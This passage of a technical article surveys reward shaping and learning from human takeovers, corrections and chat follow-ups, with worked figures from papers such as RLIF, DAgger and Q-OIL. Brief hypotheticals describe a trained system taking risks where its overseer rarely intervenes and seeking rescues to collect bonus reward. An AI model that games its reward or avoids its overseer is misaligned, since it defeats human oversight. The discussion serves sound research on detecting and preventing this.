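In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues found the error in the original proof, which had used the starting value of Φ for the leftover term instead of its current value. Suppose the worker gives +0.1 for the detour and there is no later feedback. Φ for the detour settles at −0.1, so the detour's learned value becomes 0.547 + 0.1 = 0.647. That is higher than 0.602, so the cart permanently switches to the detour.

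They confirmed this on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even when the researchers made it explore more. Adding the current Φ back at each choice fixed that, but good advice then made learning slower than no advice at all. If Φ for the detour was −0.04 when the cart collected its bonus and has since reached −0.1, the learned value contains a bonus of 0.04 but the correction subtracts 0.1. The praised action then looks 0.06 worse than it should until the learned value adjusts.

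Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged and works much like the fading action bias that Knox and Stone used. But PIES learns a second set of action values from the advice, so it also estimates how much favourable advice an action will lead to later. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. With good advice, PIES sped up learning on the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole, and it still found the best route on the small grid when the advice was bad.

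A developer has to choose how quickly the weight falls, and the best speed depends on how good the advice is. On the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues got their best results by fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but a developer with a new trainer wouldn't know which to pick. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice or give good advice too little time.

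| Method | Are the original best policies preserved? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feedback added to the reward | No | Loops can pay forever |
| Potentials for states | Yes | Someone has to turn the advice into scores for places |
| Potentials for actions (Wiewiora and colleagues) | Yes, if the system adds Φ back when choosing | Repeated advice can cancel out |
| Learned potentials (Harutyunyan and colleagues) | No, despite the original claim | Bad advice can permanently change the policy |
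| Learned potentials with the correction | Yes | Good advice slowed learning in the test |
| PIES | Yes, once the advice has faded | The developer must choose the schedule |

### Neural networks and short training runs

The theorem is about the best policy, which a real system may never reach, but it also covers nearly best policies because the same cancellation applies to every policy. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.01 short under the original one.

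A neural network's errors can undo this in practice. The network has to learn Q − Φ, so if the potentials are around 100, a 0.1% error is about 0.1. Squeezing past and taking the detour differ by only 0.055, so an error of that size could reverse the choice. Smaller potentials reduce the risk.

Standard training techniques can also break the cancellation. Many deep-learning systems clip rewards to a range such as −1 to 1. In the three-junction loop, clipping would turn the −2 between C and A into −1, so the bonuses from each lap would again total +1. Replay causes a similar problem if the potentials change during training, because bonuses stored with old potentials don't cancel against new ones. A developer can avoid this by storing only the task reward and recalculating F each time an experience is sampled. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma,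 2026) includes replay buffers and reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that place further conditions on these guarantees.

If training stops early, a poor potential can affect the final policy even when the formula is right. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance could lead the cart into a dead end behind its shelf. The cart would learn to go round with enough experience, but if a developer stopped training before then, it would still drive into the dead end. Similarly, stopping PIES halfway through its schedule would leave the advice at half strength.

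### Raw feedback in a deep-learning system

Some systems add human feedback directly to the reward and still do well. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, where important rewards arrive late. A person watched recorded play, slowed down where necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad. They could answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. A neural network with ten output heads for actions and ten for states learned to predict these judgments.

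The agent earned an extra 0.2 for taking the action that the network predicted was best, and 0.1 for reaching a state it predicted was good. It received these bonuses only when the heads agreed closely enough, because disagreement suggests that the network is guessing. The weights stayed constant throughout training. Average scores over five runs were as follows:

| Player | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
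| FRESH | 187 | −4,400 |
| Human expert (published score) | about 154 | about −4,400 |
| Deep TAMER (human feedback only) | about 180 | Not reported |
| Double DQN (game reward only) | 70.5 | Far below the expert |

Most of FRESH's large improvement in Bowling over the agent that had only the game's reward probably came from the human feedback, not from combining it with that reward. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, scored almost as high without using the game's reward. The evidence for the combination is better in Skiing, where FRESH outperformed its own feedback network playing alone. The researchers took the other systems' scores from published work, so conditions may have differed.

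FRESH did run into the loop problem early in training, when the bonuses could distract the agent from the game and leave it cycling through the same states. Xiao and colleagues penalized the agent whenever successive screens were too similar. This worked in their two games, but the penalty wouldn't apply to a cart that drives laps, because the cart's view keeps changing. For future work, they suggest converting the feedback into potentials.

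Xiao and colleagues report only about one "good" for every five "bad", the reverse of the bias Knox and Stone observed, so the trainer's attitude can't explain the cycling. The formula Xiao and colleagues use turns feedback into bonuses of 0 or more, so even a harsh trainer's judgments end up as positive reward. Developers should check the sign of the reward that reaches the system as well as the balance of praise and criticism in the log.

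High game scores suggest that the bonuses did little lasting damage in Bowling and Skiing, but they don't prove that the best policies stayed the same.

### When the goal should change

All of these repairs rely on the original reward being right. Bahrpeyma notes that classical shaping keeps the original objective as the measure of success, and distinguishes this from replacing the reward. That measure makes sense in Bowling, because the aim of the game is a high score.

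However, the cart's reward doesn't account for scraped pallets. If the worker objects to squeezing past and a developer converts her objection into potentials, the theorem guarantees that the cart will still squeeze past once it has learned its action values. Adding her raw feedback to the reward can make the cart take the detour she wanted, even though this fails the test of invariance.

A developer in this position should decide what is missing from the reward and add it openly. If squeezing past scrapes a pallet one time in four, a penalty of more than about 0.22 per scrape makes the detour the better choice. Penalizing the damage is safer than rewarding the worker's approval, since the cart can't earn anything by driving in circles. The worker's view of how bad a scraped pallet is belongs in the reward, while her hints about how to reach a shelf can still go into potentials or a fading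 bias.

A cart that takes the detour scores lower on deliveries alone, so the developer can't use the old reward to test whether this worked. The developer has to count scraped pallets as well as deliveries, and ask the worker to judge trips that weren't used in training.

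## Can an intervention itself serve as the reward?

An intervention can serve as part or all of the reward. Every takeover counts as a sign that something went wrong, so developers don't have to work out what the original reward left out. The approach depends heavily on people taking over at the right moments, and much less on how well they drive afterward.

### A takeover as a penalty

Wu and colleagues kept their driving agent's ordinary reward and added a penalty of −10 at the first step of each takeover:

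r′ₜ = rₜ − 10 if the human controls step t and the agent controlled step t − 1

r′ₜ = rₜ otherwise

A collision also carries a penalty of 10, so the agent loses as much reward when the human has to take over as when it crashes. The rest of the takeover adds no penalty, because the human is driving by then.

The penalty falls on a step that records the human's action, because the agent's proposed action never ran. In aisle 7, training would therefore penalize the worker's braking, even though braking was correct. Wu and colleagues' agent also imitates human actions, so it should still learn to brake, and the low value of that moment then passes back to the steps before it. An agent trained with the penalty but without imitation could instead learn that braking was the mistake.

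Wu and colleagues claim that the penalty leaves the best policies unchanged, because it matches a potential of −10/γ for unacceptable states and 0 for all others. Their proof assumes that people always judge a given state in the same way, which they admit is hard to maintain when supervisors vary or get tired. The proof also seems to have a gap, because a potential-based term would add the 10 back when the agent left the unacceptable state, and this penalty never does. Each extra takeover therefore lowers the total reward, so a slower route with fewer takeovers can become the best one. The effect may have been small in their driving tasks, since the reward already penalized collisions.

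### A takeover as the whole reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the task reward. The machine's last step before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. An action's value is then the negative of the expected number of future takeovers, with later ones counting less.

Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, even though avoiding the situation would be better.

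Discounting is what carries the blame back to the cause. With γ = 0.9, the step before the takeover is worth −1, the one before it −0.9, and the next −0.81. Suppose the cart is approaching a pallet so fast that it must slow down at least three steps ahead, or the worker will take over. At first the whole approach shares the blame. Once the cart has tried slowing down at different points, its action values settle as follows:

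| Steps left before the takeover | Keep going | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With one or two steps left, both choices lead to a takeover. With four left, both are worth 0 because the cart can still slow down at the next step. So the blame falls on the last choice that could have prevented the takeover.

The discount factor determines how much of the penalty is assigned to earlier steps. A cause 40 steps before the penalized step gets only −0.015 at γ = 0.9, but −0.67 at γ = 0.99, the value Luo and colleagues used.

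A cart that parked all day would get a perfect score unless people also took over when it sat idle. *Q-OIL* provides some evidence that they would, since it found that people tended to intervene when a robot's progress had stalled.

### Poor experts with good judgment

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: a robotic hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a hopper. Trained policies of varying quality played the supervising expert. In the main version, the expert compared its own action with the agent's, using a separate set of reference action values, and took over with 95% probability if

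Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with 5% probability otherwise. Here δ is how much worse the agent's action has to be before the expert objects. In another version, the expert took over at random times.

The main baselines were variants of DAgger, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions in situations the policy itself has reached. In the table, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, except in the pen results, which are success rates. The last column gives the best result among four DAgger variants for each row.

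| Task | Expert's level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 79.1 |
| Pen | 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 112.7 |
| Walker | 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
| Walker | 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 42.7 |
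| Hopper | 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Luo and colleagues write that RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants. The nine ratios in the table average about 2.3 but range from just under 1 to 5.1. The advantage is small when the expert is good. Averaging the scores for each task first reduces RLIF's advantage to between 1.4 and 2.1 times.

The system also learned from strong policies, because every run began with their demonstrations, 50 for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker. Plain imitation scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. These scores were higher than those of any DAgger variant with the weakest experts, probably because bad corrections made those variants worse. RLIF with the weakest experts did 1.2 times as well as plain imitation on the pen, 2.3 times on the walker and 1.7 times on the hopper.

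The simulated experts could also judge far better than they could act. On the walker, the reference values came from data of a 110% expert, even when a 20% expert was taking the controls. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with worse reference values:

| Quality of the judgment behind the takeovers | Score with the 110% expert | Score with the 20% expert |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 109.0 | 102.9 |
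| 60% | 85.9 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 78.9 | 33.6 |

When the intervener had both poor judgment and poor control, RLIF still beat DAgger's 20.1 but fell short of plain imitation. This is strong evidence that the method relies on the timing of takeovers.

A theorem in the paper makes the same distinction between judging and acting. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V that of the learned one, V_exp that of the expert's own behaviour, and V_ref that of the policy behind the expert's judgment. Then

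V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the other two. If the best possible value is 10, the judgment is worth 9, the expert's own actions are worth 4 and the last term is 1, RLIF falls short by at most 2. The corresponding limit for DAgger uses only V_exp and comes to 7. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but these are worst-case limits, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the expert makes the right call about stepping in more than half the time.

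Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. The arm learned from camera images and started with five mediocre demonstrations. After about 20 minutes of training, including resets, it fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in all 20 test trials. On another task, it unfolded a piece of cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds of training. The results are impressive for so little training, although an arm that succeeds 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

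### When the timing is wrong

Takeovers that have nothing to do with the machine's actions carry no information about those actions. If the worker took over at 5% of steps regardless of what the cart did, every action would be worth −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, and the cart would have no reason to prefer one to another. (Random takeovers still gave good scores on the hopper, perhaps because the starting demonstrations contained no penalties, so behaving like them paid.)

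Uneven attention is a more realistic problem. In the earlier example, the worker intervened nine times as often at pallets near her desk as at equally dangerous ones at the far end. With RLIF's reward, the average penalty for squeezing past would be 0.45 near the desk and 0.05 at the far end. The cart could learn to take risks at the far end, where she rarely intervenes. This is one way a system might learn to avoid its overseer rather than avoid making mistakes.

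A developer could correct for this with the random audits. If the worker stops 90% of dangerous moves nearby and 10% at the far end, dividing each penalty by that share gives a takeover a penalty of 1.1 near the desk and 10 at the far end. The average penalty for squeezing past is then 0.5 in both places. But the correction is fragile because the far end's figure is based on only four takeovers.

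Takeovers, like other feedback, can also come late, so the step just before a takeover may not be the worst one. A high γ helps because earlier steps still receive most of the penalty.

### Success after a rescue

A takeover also makes it harder to assign credit for any reward that comes later. Suppose the cart enters the gap in aisle 7, the worker guides it through without losing time, and the delivery arrives 40 steps later. If training credits the cart's step with everything that followed, entering the gap gets a return of 0.67. A penalty of 0.1 for the takeover reduces that to 0.57, which is still slightly more than the 0.55 for the detour. The cart would learn to enter the gap and rely on a worker to guide it through.

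*ForceRFT* (2026), which presents a method for training robots to adjust their movements by touch, makes the general point that success after a human recovery doesn't show that the machine's earlier actions were good. Conversely, if the attempt later fails, training may count the failure against the person's correction.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes*, avoid both errors by giving the outcome label only to the stretch that the machine controlled after the last intervention. Their method, HABC, fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On a successful cart trip with two takeovers, the rule would work like this:

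| Steps | In control | Outcome label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Cart | None | Stays in the replay buffer |
| 61–70 | Worker | None | Actions to copy |
| 71–140 | Cart | None | Stays in the replay buffer |
| 141–150 | Worker | None | Actions to copy |
| 151–200 | Cart | Success | Teaches the system which states lead to success |

A trip without takeovers gets the label throughout.

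The labelled stretches train an estimate p of the chance of success from each state. A second estimate predicts how many steps remain, and it learns only from successful attempts. The robot then learns to copy its own successful steps, each with a weight of

g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p)A₁ + pA₂]

A₁ is the change in the log-odds of success, and A₂ is the number of steps saved compared with normal progress. The weight depends mostly on A₁ when success is doubtful and mostly on A₂ when it is likely. For example, at normal speed, a step that raises p, the probability of success, from 20% to 50% gets a weight of 1.8, and one that lowers it from 50% to 20% gets 0.4.

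Fang and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot, with 50 trials for each result:

| Task | Demonstrations only | After three rounds of HABC | Best version after further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a soft pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and put a bottle in it | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a pouch and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The gains on the first two tasks are large. On the third, successes rose from 6 to 11 after three rounds, which could be chance. The final column probably overstates the gains a little because it reports the best of the later versions.

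It isn't clear how much the credit rule contributed. Fang and colleagues didn't compare HABC with and without it, and the closest comparison also changed how training weighted each step. Operators who took over also generally finished the task themselves. Those attempts had no final machine-controlled stretch to label, so the rule could only withhold credit.

The rule also needs an accurate record of who was in control, and it doesn't use a takeover as evidence about the steps before it. Steps 1–60 get no label, although the worker evidently objected to how they ended, which RLIF would record with its −1.

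### Setting values directly

Proxy value methods set targets for the action values directly, without using a reward. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave high values to the actions people demonstrated and low values to the actions they overrode. People trained agents with the method on several control tasks, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

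Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted it for real robots. At each step under human control, training pushes the action values towards

Q(s, human action) = +1

Q(s, overridden action) = −1

and at every step, whoever was in control, it also pushes them towards

Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′)

This last rule is ordinary value learning without the reward, and it spreads the labelled values to unlabelled steps. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values, and an added imitation term trains it to copy the human's actions.

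At step 4,210, the target is −1 for continuing through the gap and +1 for braking. The overridden action gets its own negative label even though it never ran, so the worker's braking is not penalized, whereas Wu and colleagues' rule does penalize it. This works only if the log records the action the cart was about to take.

The step before the takeover takes its value from the best next action. With proxy values, that action is worth +1 once the cart has learned to brake, so with γ = 0.9 the approach to the gap is worth about +0.9. Under RLIF, the approach could never be worth more than 0. The cart learns what to do at the gap but not to stay away from it, and the proxy values may even draw it towards places where the worker has driven before.

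Peng, Liu and Zhou trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive down a corridor, and both that robot and a four-legged one to follow a person. Each task took about 7 minutes of human supervision and no more than 15 minutes in total. They compared the results with behavioural cloning, which simply copies human demonstrations, using a similar amount of data and 20 trials for each test:

| Robot and test | Behavioural cloning | Proxy values |
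|---|---|---|
| Wheeled: drive down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Wheeled: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Wheeled: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Wheeled: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Wheeled: stop when the person being followed stops | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged: follow a person round a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The four-legged robot that only copied demonstrations lost sight of the person and couldn't recover, probably because its data contained few such moments.

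Learning from live interventions beat learning from demonstrations, but these figures don't show that the proxy values were responsible. The robot trained with interventions also learned from its own mistakes and a person's corrections, which any DAgger variant would have provided too. In a driving simulator, where a trained agent stood in for the human, the method did outperform two other ways of learning from interventions, and it needed less help than the original proxy value method.

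A target of +1 for every human action also assumes that people correct well. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes another vision-language-action model, likewise marks every human correction as good, and acknowledges that this is reasonable only if experts always correct well. In *Q-OIL*, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, even though the participants were familiar with operating robots remotely. A +1 for every correction therefore looks too generous.

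*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a method that adjusts, for each state, how much the robot copies the person and how much it follows the learned action values. This is possible because the method keeps a task reward, 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, from which the robot can learn that a correction was poor.

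## What happens when human corrections become training examples?

A system that trains on human corrections learns what it should have done instead, which it can't learn from a penalty alone. But it also copies hurried or mistaken corrections, and it can't learn to do better than the person by imitation alone.

### Why small errors add up

The simplest way to use the worker's 500 steps is behavioural cloning, which copies them by minimising

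L = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

summed over her recorded steps. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the system will later face the same kinds of situation as in its training data. The cart's own actions determine what it sees next, so the assumption fails. If the cart drifts towards a shelf, it reaches a position that the worker never got into. It has no example to copy there, which makes another mistake more likely.

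Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell's on how bad this can get. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert visits. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the maximum loss on a 100-step task, so the bound is uninformative. If each mistake added one step's loss and did no further harm, the extra loss would be only Tε = 1.

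These figures are orders of magnitude, and a real system would usually fall between them. Ross and colleagues also cite the example of a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use the model has only its own last prediction. With a 1% error rate, their formula gives about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and 29 over 100, so a task ten times as long leads to roughly 55 times as many mistakes.

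### Collecting labels where the learner goes

DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, works in rounds. The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns to copy those runs. The policy then drives while the expert records what she would have done in each state it visits. Training adds these labels to the earlier data and fits a new policy to everything, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee becomes

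J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

ε is the error rate in states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With the same 100 steps and 1% error rate, the middle term is 1 if u is 1, and 5 if the expert needs up to five steps to recover from a mistake. But if a single mistake can jam the cart for the rest of the trip, u is about 100 and the bound is no better than before.

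The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, which suggests hundreds of rounds when u is 5. Its proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true of the losses used to train deep networks. And ε could well exceed 1%, because the learner gets into harder situations than the expert does. The practical evidence is still encouraging, since DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in a racing game, where a person supplied the labels, and in Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planner supplied them.

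### Labels from takeovers

DAgger is awkward for a human expert because the worker would have to name the right action at each of the cart's 9,500 steps while the cart did something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that people probably give worse labels when their controls seem to respond late. In their version, the person decides when to take over, and has full control and produces labels only during the takeover. It outperformed both DAgger and behavioural cloning in simulated and real driving. But if the worker doesn't notice a dangerous move, that move produces no label.

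Takeovers supply few examples, and they come from unusual places. A cart that copied only the worker's 500 steps would know how to back away from a pallet but not how to cross a clear aisle. Developers can therefore keep the cart's own steps as examples too and give each step a weight:

L = −Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), with wᵢ = (share wanted for the group) / (share of the group in the log)

A method called intervention-weighted regression gives the human steps and the machine's steps half of the training each. Sirius also raises the human share to about half, and it gives little or no weight to the machine's steps just before a takeover, since those led to the trouble. On the cart's log, with ten steps dropped before each takeover, the weights would be:

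| Steps | Number | Weight of each | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in control | 500 | 10 | 50% |
| Cart, last ten before a takeover | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Cart, all others | 9,000 | 0.56 | 50% |

The weights can make up for some of what the worker missed. She stopped 40 dangerous moves and overlooked 40 others. If the network can't tell these 80 situations apart, a copy trained without weights brakes half the time, because its examples are split equally between braking and carrying on. With the weights, the braking examples count for 400 and the others for 22, so the copy brakes about 95% of the time.

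The weighting also gives her mistakes more influence. Suppose she made 10 unnecessary takeovers at wide gaps, and the cart passed 90 similar gaps without her stepping in. With weighting, the copy would brake at 67% of such gaps instead of 10%.

Developers should leave the steps just before a takeover out of the examples to copy but keep them in the log, because they still need them for takeover predictors and action values. How many to leave out depends on how long people wait before taking over. The people in *Q-OIL* tended to wait until progress had stalled, so dropping only the final step would leave most of the bad steps in the training data. Dropping too many does little harm in the cart's case, since it has 9,000 others.

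### Hurried rescues and the limit of the teacher's skill

In a pilot study for *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored human actions against a well-trained reference policy, using the estimated number of steps left to the goal. An action scores 1 if it is as good as the best one and 2 if it doubles the remaining steps. Actions averaged 1.91 in full human demonstrations and 3.16 during takeovers. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

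These scores depend on learned value estimates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that takeovers are poor examples to imitate. A person who takes over starts from a bad position they didn't create, and often has to act at once. Luo and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a safety driver brakes just before a collision.

Even careful corrections limit a learner that only imitates, because it is trained to agree perfectly with its teacher. The guarantees for behavioural cloning and DAgger only bound how far the learner might fall behind the expert. In the pilot study, the robots learned from both people and a task reward, and their final policies chose actions with higher estimated values than the human actions in the same states.

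The final policies often used a different method from the person's, such as gripping an object from the other side. Mixing two good methods can be worse than using either alone. If the worker passes an obstacle on the left and the cart has learned to pass it on the right, a network that outputs a single steering angle might average the two and steer the cart into the obstacle.

### Corrections as experience instead of examples

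HIL-SERL uses corrections to learn action values, so the robot isn't limited by the teacher's skill. It stores each human step, along with the task reward and the next state, in both its demonstration buffer and its online buffer. Human steps are therefore sampled often in training, but the objective doesn't require the robot to repeat them. If a correction doesn't lead to reward, its estimated action value should eventually be low.

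The method can require frequent human intervention. In the five-task comparison in *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL's human intervention rate ranged from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel, which also had the lowest success rate, 75%. *UniIntervene++* kept the same learning algorithm but let automatic controllers supply most of the corrections. Average success rose from 84% to 90% and the human intervention rate fell to 0.8%, so the corrections evidently don't have to come from a person to be useful.

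### Corrections as hints

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a suggestion about what to try. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b, and the system learns two sets of action values:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_hint(s, a) → r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

with b = 0 when the robot is in control. The policy favours actions with a high Q_hint, and a weak imitation term (with a weight of about 0.1) also pulls it towards the human actions.

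Both targets take the value of the next state from Q_task, so the bonus can't spread to the steps before a takeover. If the warehouse cart used a single set of values and b were 0.1, ten steps of human control would be worth about 0.96 in bonuses, almost as much as an immediate delivery. The cart would learn to drive into trouble to be rescued. In a simulated test, larger bonuses made the version with a single set of values worse, while the version with two sets was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

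The bonus has less effect as the cart gathers its own experience. At the first gap in aisle 7, squeezing past has a value of 0.602 and the detour 0.547. The bonus raises the value of the worker's detours to 0.647, so the cart tries the detour too, but its own detours get no bonus. If the log contains five of the worker's detours, the average bonus drops to 0.05 once the cart has made five of its own. The detour's value is then 0.597, and the cart goes back to squeezing past (leaving aside the imitation term). Like Knox and Stone's fading biases, the bonus wouldn't protect the pallets.

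The main test with real people was small. Four participants supervised training on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, with six methods. That makes 48 runs, or one per person for each task and method. Two of the six methods were versions of *Q-OIL*, with and without the imitation term. The others were:

| Use of corrections | Method | Result with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Copy them | HG-DAgger | Learned something, but trailed *Q-OIL* |
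| Penalize the step before a takeover | RLIF | Failed to learn in the time allowed |
| Add them to the replay buffers | HIL-SERL | Failed to learn in the time allowed |
| Copy them while learning from reward | BC+RL | Trailed *Q-OIL* |

The methods had 8,000 steps to learn the block task and 12,000 to learn the can task, so their failures show that they learned slowly, not that they never work. RLIF and HIL-SERL have both succeeded on real robots in other studies.

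The researchers conclude more broadly that hints work better than directly imitating corrections, penalizing them or simply adding them to the buffer. This conclusion comes from longer runs with a simulated supervisor, and the results depend on how that supervisor behaves. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers came at random, and HG-DAgger did better when the supervisor reacted to single bad actions. The researchers preferred a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With that supervisor, the six methods ranked in the same order as with the real participants. This is a good reason to prefer it, but agreement on six methods, two of them nearly identical, is limited evidence.

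BC+RL is *Q-OIL* with b = 0, so comparing the two best isolates the effect of the bonus. The researchers used both methods to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. *Q-OIL* put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, and BC+RL never did. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, *Q-OIL* succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and BC+RL in 3. *Q-OIL* also needed less human help during training. People were in control for 18% of the steps on the first task, compared with 25% for BC+RL, and for 11% on the second, compared with 24%.

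### Learning from a user's next message

A chatbot user rarely takes the controls, but her next message often contains a correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often fix its answer once it has read the complaint. Their method shows the model its earlier answer twice, once with the original conversation x and once with the user's follow-up o added as a hint. For each token yᵢ of the answer (a word or part of one), it calculates

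Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose a user asked for a plain yes or no and then complains about a longer answer. If the hint lowers the probability of a superfluous word from 60% to 3%, A is −3.0 and training makes the word less likely. If it raises another word from 20% to 40%, A is +0.7. An unrelated follow-up, such as a sum after a request for an email, gives values close to zero. The full loss is

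L = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, o, earlier tokens))

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training changes only the distribution without the hint, so the model learns to answer the first time as it would have answered after the complaint.

The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected for containing feedback. As a check, they also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the logged answers:

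| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | Trained on follow-ups | Trained to copy logged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality, AI judge) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

Copying did so badly partly because the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and some were worse than Qwen3-4B's own. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A chat log consists mostly of the system's answers, so a developer who uses all of it as training examples will train the model to copy answers that users objected to.

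According to the paper's abstract, the follow-up method doesn't reduce other abilities, but the smaller model lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6. The users in the logs were also correcting another model's mistakes, which is the problem DAgger was designed to avoid. A system that learned from its own live conversations might gain more.

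### Learning from rewrites and edits

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, turn a complaint into a pair of answers. GPT-4o classified about 27% of user messages in a large chat log as renewed attempts that included feedback. For these, a model rewrites its original answer y⁻ in line with the feedback to produce y⁺. Training then minimises

L = −log σ(β[log π(y⁺ | x, p)/π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p)/π_ref(y⁻ | x, p)])

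where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how sharply training separates the answers, and p is a short summary of the user's preferences from past chats. The loss falls as the model makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, compared with the frozen copy.

An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to real users' requests. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of the time, and the trained model won 52.0%. A model trained on fresh answers, written without seeing the user's complaint or the first attempt, won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 points gained didn't depend on the complaint.

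Filtering mattered more. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. With this filter, they report a gain of 23.4 points on the same test when the model also received the preference summary, but only 2.5 without the filter. A drawback of the filter is that AI judges can miss real fixes, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. The method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but there simulated users made the complaints and pointed to known errors.

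A user's edit gives a pair directly, with the edited draft as y⁺ and the model's draft as y⁻. Jin and colleagues' model wrote all its own rewrites, so their results don't measure how well training on user edits works. Users often add facts that the model couldn't have known. If a user inserts the date of a meeting, training on the edit could teach the model to invent dates. A developer could limit training to changes that the original request supports.

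### When one complaint becomes a rule

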